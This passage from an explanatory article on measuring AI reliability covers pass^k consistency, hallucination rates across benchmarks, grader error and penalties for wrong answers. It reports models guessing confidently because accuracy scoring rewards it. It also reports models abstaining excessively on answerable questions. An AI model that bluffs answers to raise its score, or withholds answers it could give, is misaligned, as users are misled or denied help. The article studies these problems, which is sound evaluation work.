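A drop from about 97% to 86% is much smaller than independent errors would produce. If every answer had the same chance of being wrong, a model with 96% accuracy would get 16 right in a row 52% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy would do so 72% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, which would imply 70%, but it scored 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. It is very dependable on most families, which makes it much more like the steady model above than the erratic one.

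DeepMind also chose questions that were difficult for models. A seed question qualified only if at least one model in a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The panel models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and were available in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and that a failure on it would look absurd.

This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but the scores do not estimate how often a model gets easy questions wrong in ordinary use. The filter removed every seed that the whole panel answered correctly, so a model that scores 92.4% here presumably fails on far fewer than 7.6% of the simple questions people ask it.

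The human comparison also needs care. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models. If their errors were independent, people with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, though human errors surely cluster too.

The total also combines results on images and text, which test rather different abilities. Rojas notes that 79 of the 136 families include images, and mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. A company that uses a model only for text should look for separate text results before drawing conclusions from the overall score.

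### Consistency in the Princeton study

Humanity's First Exam tests single answers. The broadest study of agents is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 validation tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

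The study has twelve measures, which cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well agents predict their own failures, and safety. The one closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, then:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 with five successes or none, 0.36 with four or one, and 0.04 with three or two. The formula equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it rescales the variation between attempts, p(1 − p), to run from 1 for no variation to 0 for the most possible. On this measure the steady model scores 1 and the erratic model scores 0.36.

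Five runs make models look more consistent than they are, because a short series of identical results often happens by chance. The erratic model would average about 0.49 over five runs instead of 0.36. The published conference paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation, so readers should check which version a quoted figure comes from.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. The rise was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Across runs of the same task, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely.

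Faulty tasks don't seem to explain the inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 clean ones and found that accuracy was markedly higher on the clean tasks, but consistency was not reliably better. The comparison matters because marking errors can greatly lower pass^k. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of good attempts at random, even a perfect agent will have a pass^8 of only 85%.

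Rephrasing the instructions also lowered some models' accuracy noticeably, whereas simulated tool failures and altered data formats had little effect on most models. This fits the design of Humanity's First Exam, in which a model has to handle variants as well as repeats.

The study is narrow in scope, with one agent set-up per benchmark and only 26 tasks on one benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues add that running agents at temperature 0 may overstate the consistency users would get, since some agents need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

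### Consistent failure and the choice of k

The Princeton formula gives a perfect consistency score of 1 to a model that fails every task on every run. This scoring complicates one of the study's findings, that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to tackle a task and so vary more between runs. But smaller models could also score well by failing many tasks on every run, and outcome consistency alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

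A task that a model always fails raises its score on the Princeton consistency measure, so consistency should be published alongside accuracy, never instead of it. Such a task adds nothing to a pass^k score. The Princeton measure is still useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, where a higher score means that a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. Consistency isn't desirable for some uses, such as Rabanser and colleagues' example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

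A stronger version of the complaint is that reliability is just capability, because a model that never fails is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two models can have the same score and differ in consistency, as the steady and erratic models do.

The other common objection is that k is arbitrary, and that an evaluator can make any imperfect model look bad by choosing a large one. This is true. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks on which the model never fails, and a model that is right four times out of five may have a pass^8 of only 17%. The choice of k can also change how models rank. In the *Bank-World* results, the Gemini agent was ahead of Grok at k = 2 and k = 4 but behind at k = 8.

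Evaluators can mostly resolve this by choosing k to match how the agent will be used. If an agent runs the same payroll job every month, k = 12 gives the chance of a year without a failure. If there is no obvious choice of k, they can publish the whole curve, since one batch of n attempts gives pass^k for every k up to n. The curve also shows whether any tasks succeeded on every attempt. Opus's scores on *Bank-World* level off at 24% because six tasks never failed, while Gemini's fall to zero.

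Pass^k also doesn't measure how bad each failure is, whereas worst-at-k and the Princeton severity score do. It also distinguishes models poorly once failures become rare. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a pass^8 of 99.2%, and one that fails a tenth as often has a pass^8 of 99.9%. Telling them apart takes thousands of attempts, whatever the value of k.

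## Defining and counting hallucinations

Success scores group false answers with abstentions. To count false answers separately, an evaluator has to decide what makes an answer false, whether to count whole responses or individual claims, what total to divide by, and who grades the answers. These choices can change a hallucination rate by tens of percentage points and reverse the ranking of two models.

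### False, unfaithful or unsupported

A summary can be a hallucination under one common definition and acceptable under another. This is true of each of three summaries a model might write of a travel article that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The first repeats "Sydney", which matches the article but is false. The second says "Canberra", which is true but contradicts the article. The third also says "Canberra" but cites a book that does not exist, so the statement is true but unsupported.

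The right definition of a hallucination depends on the job. A general chatbot should get the facts right, whereas a tool that summarizes contracts should report what the contract says. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a test of faithfulness to source documents, built with the legal software company Harvey. Agents write legal documents from a case file, and a checker looks for statements that contradict the file, material wrongly attributed to it, and specific claims with no basis in it. The checker doesn't cover citations to case law, so a memo that cites an invented court ruling could still pass.

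Evaluators also differ on whether the cause of an error matters. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes errors that come from faulty reasoning, such as bad arithmetic, or from out-of-date training data. Other benchmarks count every wrong answer, which is easier because a grader can tell that an answer is wrong but usually not what caused it.

### Responses, claims and citations

A long response can contain dozens of claims, and a single false one makes the whole response count as a hallucination. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, a response with five claims has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error, and a response with 20 claims has a 33% chance. If the model halved its error rate per claim to 1% but wrote 20 claims per response instead of five, its error rate per response would still rise from 9.6% to 18.2%.

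OpenAI has published both figures for some models. According to Aigazine, a news site, the company's tests on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations gave these results:

| Model | False claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of claims with errors fell by almost half, but the share of responses with at least one error fell by only about a third. Longer answers or a change in how errors cluster within responses could explain the difference.

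The same issue came up with GPT-5.5. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, and notes that the model also makes many more claims, which gives it more chances to get one wrong. The 23% is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Taken literally, it implies that at most about 81% of the older model's claims were correct.

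The rate per claim better shows how far a reader can trust a given sentence. The rate per response matters more when one error spoils the whole document, as it might in a legal filing. An evaluator can also count by citation, checking either that the source exists or that it supports the claim. Checking for support takes much more work and, as HalluHard's results show, finds far more errors.

### Choosing the denominator

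Short factual questions avoid the problem of units, because each response contains one claim. They still leave a choice of denominator. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 800 |
| Partly correct | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | 200 | 150 |
| Abstained | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 15% |
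| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 23.5% | 15.8% |
| Wrong, as a share of non-correct responses | 50% | 75% |

Model B looks better on the first two rates and much worse on the third. All three are correct calculations, and a developer could truthfully call any of them the hallucination rate.

The share of all questions answered falsely is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The share of attempted questions answered falsely is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. The last rate excludes the questions the model got right and measures how often it gave a false answer to the rest. Model B failed to answer 200 questions correctly and gave false answers to 150 of them (75%). Model A failed on 400 and gave false answers to 200 (50%).

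The last rate is useful because it separates a model's accuracy from its tendency to guess. But it can also rise when a model improves. If Model A correctly answered 100 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would have 700 correct answers and the same 200 wrong ones. Its rate would still go up from 50% to 66.7%, because the denominator would shrink from 400 to 300.

A model that knows very little can also score well by abstaining. On an earlier version of the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 1%. The rate therefore needs to appear next to accuracy, and a reader who has both can recover the share of all questions that the model got wrong:

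wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

This is 50% × 40% = 20% for Model A and 75% × 20% = 15% for Model B. Publishing the four counts is even better, because readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### AA-Omniscience

The best-known benchmark that calculates hallucination rate as a share of non-correct responses is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know.

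Models answer from memory, without a search tool. They are instructed to say when they don't know an answer, because this is better than getting it wrong. This is fairer than marking models down for guessing without warning them, but it also means the results are for models that have been told to be cautious.

Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partly correct and not attempted answers.

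The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. It warns against comparing the new scores with the old. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives these as the leading results:

| Highest accuracy | | Lowest hallucination rate | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 4% |
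| Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh) | 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh) | 66% | Command A+ | 14% |

The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. No model appears in both lists.

The page also gives a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 at its Max setting scores 46 and answers 68% correctly, so it must get about 22% wrong. The remaining 10% or so are abstentions and partial answers, which puts its hallucination rate near 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong.

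Fable gives a false answer to roughly one question in five, against one in twenty for Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap between 69% and 11% is real, but those figures are not percentages of all questions. Fable also answers about nine more questions in every hundred correctly.

Artificial Analysis also uses the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Under those weights, if Model A learned 100 more answers, it would gain 1 point for accuracy but lose 0.83 points for its higher hallucination rate, a net gain of only 0.17 points.

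### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory. Most people use chatbots for longer answers, over several turns, and often with web search. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark is closer to that kind of use. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the conversation has three answers. The tested model is told to cite a source for its factual claims.

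For the three subjects other than programming, a grading system splits each answer into claims and picks five at random. It then searches the web for each cited source and reads the full text, including PDF files. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or if the source does not support what the model wrote. In one example from the paper, a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the cited paper requires their answers not to change over time.

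Programming answers rarely cite sources, so there the grader looks for invented packages, functions or arguments, and marks the whole response as a hallucination if it finds any. Fan and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced, with these results:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
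| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The average is odd because it combines a share of claims in three subjects with a share of responses in the fourth, programming. Without programming, Opus's average hallucination rate falls from 71.5% to 30.6% with web search, a bigger improvement than the published averages show. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal questions.

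Search was much better at preventing false references than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the source still failed to support 51.6% of claims, down from 73.8%. An evaluator who checked only the references would have reported a rate of about 6% for a model that failed the full check on more than half its claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that these failures occurred partly because the models could not open PDF files, the format of many papers.

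Hallucination rates also depend on the number of turns. In the subjects with citations, rates rose as conversations went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, rates fell, apparently because users' follow-up questions tend to be narrower ("fix this function"). A test that stopped after one answer would therefore have given lower rates for legal advice and higher rates for code.

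HalluHard's denominator includes only cited claims, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model's uncited claims are false. It also takes five claims from each answer, which makes long and short answers count about equally. This is sensible for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many false claims a user would see in a full response.

### How grading errors shift the rate

Both benchmarks rely on a model to do the grading, and it can err in either direction. If h is the true hallucination rate, s is the share of hallucinations that the grader catches, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then:

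measured rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. A model with a true hallucination rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 22%, while one with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 9.3%, almost double. The first model hallucinates four times as often as the second, but its measured rate is only 2.4 times as high.

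An evaluator who knows s and f can undo the error by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

To estimate s and f, people have to grade a sample of the same answers. The sample needs enough hallucinations and enough good answers to measure each kind of mistake separately, but many benchmarks publish only an overall rate of agreement. To test HalluHard's grader, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten responses, which took about ten hours. The grader agreed with the students on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgments. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments, so some of the disagreement comes from claims that are hard to judge.

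A grader that agrees with people on 87.9% of claims could still put the hallucination rate well above or below its true value. The measured rate of unsupported content for Opus with web search was 29.5% on research questions. If the grader disagreed with people on 12.1% of these claims, the true rate could be anywhere from 17.4%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to 41.6%, if every one was a missed hallucination. Real mistakes probably fall on both sides and partly cancel, but the agreement rate isn't enough to determine by how much.

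A grader that makes the same mistakes with every model shrinks the gaps between their scores without changing their order, provided it does better than chance. The order can change if the grader is more lenient with some models, such as those whose writing resembles its own. Artificial Analysis tested for this on the legal benchmark, where models from three companies grade the work against a checklist. It found minimal bias but still averages the three verdicts.

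Grading instructions also affect the count. The 2025 instructions for AA-Omniscience require a numerical answer to match the reference to its last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 meters. Another accepts "100.2 million" where the reference is "100 million", yet a third marks "28.1 million" as only partly correct where the reference is 28. A grader could reasonably follow either of the last two examples.

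Such borderline cases affect some models more than others. In the invented results above, only Model A gave partial answers, 50 in total. Marking them all as wrong would raise Model A's hallucination rate from 50% to 62.5%. Marking them all as correct would also raise it, to 57.1%, because there would be fewer non-correct responses to divide by. Model B's rate would stay at 75% either way.

When a benchmark changes its grader, its results may shift even if the models stay the same. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it matched human grading better than three alternatives. Version 1.1 of the benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead.

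### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. The two companies measure factual error quite differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's answer as factually wrong. It reports the share of responses with any factual error and how often the new model repeats the flagged error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates should be far higher than those in everyday use. The GPT-5.2 figures came from prompts meant to resemble ordinary conversations, so comparing them with Astra's would make Astra look much worse than it is.

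Choosing conversations in which older models failed also gives a new model a small advantage, as thezvi points out. An older model got every conversation in the set wrong at least once, but the set omits other questions that the new model may find hard. The comparison shows that Astra fixes many of the errors users complained about, but not how many new kinds of error it makes.

Anthropic tests models on factual questions that they must answer without search or other tools. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes three such benchmarks, which grade each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main result is correct answers minus incorrect ones. Errors are therefore counted per question, and the setup is much closer to AA-Omniscience than to OpenAI's tests.

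Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all non-correct responses, so such a model's rate must rise, because it gives more incorrect answers and fewer non-correct responses overall. A report of accuracy alone would show the increase in correct answers but not the increase in incorrect ones.

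The settings behind a published figure can also be unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave the model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. Two figures in the same post may therefore come from different settings, so a user who picks one setting may not get both scores. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

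### Why rates from different benchmarks don't compare

GPT-5 is old, but evaluators have tested it in enough ways to show how far apart the published rates for one model can be. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports one of the lowest figures in the table below, which comes from Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize documents.

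| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Divided by | Rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary prompts | A false claim | All claims | 1.1% |
| Vectara | A summary that departs from the supplied document | All summaries | 1.4% |
| OpenAI, ordinary prompts | A response with at least one major error | All responses | 7.3% |
| HalluHard, without web search | A claim that its citation does not support, or a response with invented code | Cited claims, or programming responses | 71.8% |
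| AA-Omniscience, first version | A wrong answer | Non-correct responses | 81% |

The tests also used different versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's figures are for the version that reasons before answering, which scored 64.8% on HalluHard instead of 71.8%. The AA-Omniscience figure is for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

Using the same denominator would remove only part of the gap. GPT-5 answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so its 81% hallucination rate means it got about 49% of all the questions wrong. That is still nearly seven times the 7.3% of responses in which OpenAI found a major error. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the questions, since AA-Omniscience selects ones that leading models find hard, while OpenAI's prompts resemble everyday use.

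Even a small change in the kind of question can affect the measured hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues used the same wording to ask models about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about ones they had made up. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training data usually contains some trace of a real but obscure paper, which is enough to encourage a guess. A benchmark built from invented names would therefore give lower rates than one built from little-known real ones, and neither rate would predict how often a model misleads people who ask about well-known subjects.

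Comparisons are safest between models tested on the same version of a benchmark, with the same instructions, tools and grader. Someone choosing a model for a particular job can also test the candidates on a few hundred questions from that job, picking the denominator based on how much harm a false answer would do.

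## Weighing wrong answers against abstentions

One model can be more accurate than another and also hallucinate more often. Combining accuracy and hallucination rate in one score requires deciding how many correct answers a wrong answer should cancel out. Ordinary accuracy sets that number at zero. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so a model that is only 10% sure of an answer still gains 0.1 points on average by giving it.

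In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked two older OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They then asked the questions again with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
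| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its accuracy was lower in the first comparison only because it abstained.

### Why hallucinations arise and why they last

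The argument first appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which explains separately why errors arise and why they persist.

Errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so one could also sort true statements from false ones by accepting those above a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text, which pretraining encourages.

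Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

This result applies only to the pretrained model. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce false statements, and the finished model can avoid them by abstaining. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable.

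Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, only WildBench gave any, and even there "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing false statements. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

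Neither explanation depends on the other. Scoring by accuracy would reward guessing even if the pretraining proof were wrong, and a better scoring rule can't supply a birthday that was missing from the model's training data.

To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four of the best models at the time. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they were inconsistent.

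| | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score when errors cost 1 point | Same score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every model's score when the prompt stated a penalty for errors. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how often developers have rejected such methods because of it. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and this happened while accuracy was still the usual headline score.

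### Deriving the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating the scoring rule in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If q is the chance that the model's answer is correct, then:

expected score from answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0, which simplifies to q > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer exactly when its confidence q exceeds the threshold t.

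| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2. Its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses.

The same rule appears on other scales. The 2026 prompts give t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the rest. At t = 0.75 it scores 0.30 with penalties and 0.825 with rewards for abstaining. A model that always abstains would score 0.75 with those rewards, so 0.825 is less impressive than it looks. Any published score of this kind should therefore appear next to the score for always abstaining.

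### The net score

AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the case t = 0.5, because each wrong answer cancels one correct answer. Anthropic's tests of factual questions also use this penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy but object that 50% confidence is not the right cut-off for every use.

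The choice of penalty can decide which model wins. Applying other penalties to the AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.1 (about 68% right and 22% wrong) and Gemini 4 Carbon (59% and 5%) gives:

| Penalty | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 44 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −130 | 14 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.53, or a threshold of roughly 35%. Fable is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer even if it had less than a 35% chance of being right. The lower rows are rough because the models were instructed to prefer abstaining to being wrong, but not given a penalty of 3 or 9. Either model might have abstained more if given those penalties.

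### Plotting errors against the share of questions answered

A penalty score measures a model at one level of caution. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that an evaluator can plot to see how the model would do at other levels. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

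To draw the curve, the evaluator has the model answer every question and records a confidence score for each answer, for instance by asking the model whether its answer is true and taking the probability it assigns to "True". The evaluator then sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

Here are invented results for two models that each get six of ten questions right:

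| Answers kept, most confident first | Error rate, informative confidence | Error rate, uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 7 of 10 | 14% | 43% |
| 10 of 10 | 40% | 40% |

Both models have 60% accuracy, but only the one with informative confidence becomes more reliable when it answers just the questions it is surest about. How many it should answer depends on the penalty for errors. With a 1-point penalty, it scores highest by answering seven questions, getting six right and one wrong for 5 points. With a 3-point penalty, it scores highest by answering only four.

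A calibration score, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, can't replace the curve. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of filtering the answers of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,000 trivia questions. One filter used the model's own estimate that its answer was true, adjusted to match its past accuracy. The other used a copy of the model trained to recognize correct answers.

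| | Coverage, t = 0.65 | Error rate | Coverage, t = 0.85 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Trained filter | 41% | 16.2% | 20.9% | 11.3% |

At the lower threshold, the two filters have nearly equal coverage, so the trained filter is clearly better. At 0.85, the model's own estimate has an error rate of zero but lets through only two answers. Someone who saw only the error rates at that threshold would pick the worse filter.

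On a second set of questions, from NQ-Open, both filters scored below always abstaining when averaged over the two thresholds. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the confidence figures using trivia questions, and the adjustment did not work well on the NQ-Open questions. Their grading required an exact match with a reference answer and rejected some good answers, but correcting the cases they reviewed barely changed the trivia result.

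### Models that abstain too much

A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless. Hallucination benchmarks can therefore reward excessive caution, just as accuracy rewards guessing.

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models on questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asks for a short overview of a randomly chosen person, work or other subject, along with three specific facts. An abstention earns one of the three available points, so answering pays only if the model expects to get more than one fact right. Four of the models show how little an abstention rate reveals by itself:

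| | Abstained | Answers that did not match the subject | Accuracy, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 55.9% | 49.6% | 29.5% |

The middle column excludes abstentions. GPT-5-mini has the lowest rate in that column of all 25 models, but it declined half the questions, whereas GPT-5 answered nine in ten with a nearly identical rate. GPT-oss-20b abstained even more often than GPT-5-mini, and about half of the answers it gave described the wrong thing.

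Robertson and colleagues conclude that the last three models in the table abstain too much. They may be right, but a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model would have answered correctly if it hadn't abstained. The SimpleQA results at the start of this section allow a rough check for GPT-5-mini. When prompted to guess, its abstentions fell by 61.7 percentage points, while its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining was usually better on those questions, even with a penalty as low as 1.

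Evaluators can run this check on other benchmarks by repeating the questions the model declined and requiring an answer. If the fraction of these forced answers that are correct is greater than t, the model is abstaining too often for that threshold.

Another approach is to compare how often models abstain on questions that have no answer and on questions that do. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as a holiday called the Octave of Florian. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

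Among six small open models, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. But a model that refused everything would score 0%, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common, real concepts. The three models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Their low rates may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

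Some of the abstentions on real concepts were probably reasonable. The questions came from templates, and the answer that a concept has no particular place of origin may be correct. But Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false or invented claims about related things, so an evaluator who treats every abstention as harmless will miss some hallucinations.

### Is the penalty arbitrary?

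No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues accept this, giving the example that a chatbot that invents the meaning of an acronym does less harm than one that invents an elevator's weight limit.

They reply that the prompt should state the threshold. Grading is then fair even if the threshold is arbitrary or random, because the model can adjust to it. One model could in principle score best at every stated threshold. When the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses more often wins if the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often wins if it is high. Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise told students how many points they would lose for a wrong answer.

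This addresses the complaint about fairness, but a buyer still has to choose a penalty for wrong answers. They can base it on how much harm a wrong answer does in their application compared with the good a correct one does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the penalty is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. An evaluator who doesn't know the application can test several thresholds and publish the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each.

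A stated threshold also makes the test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues concede, since users rarely include one in a question. A model that follows a threshold well when given one may still guess too often when it isn't.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

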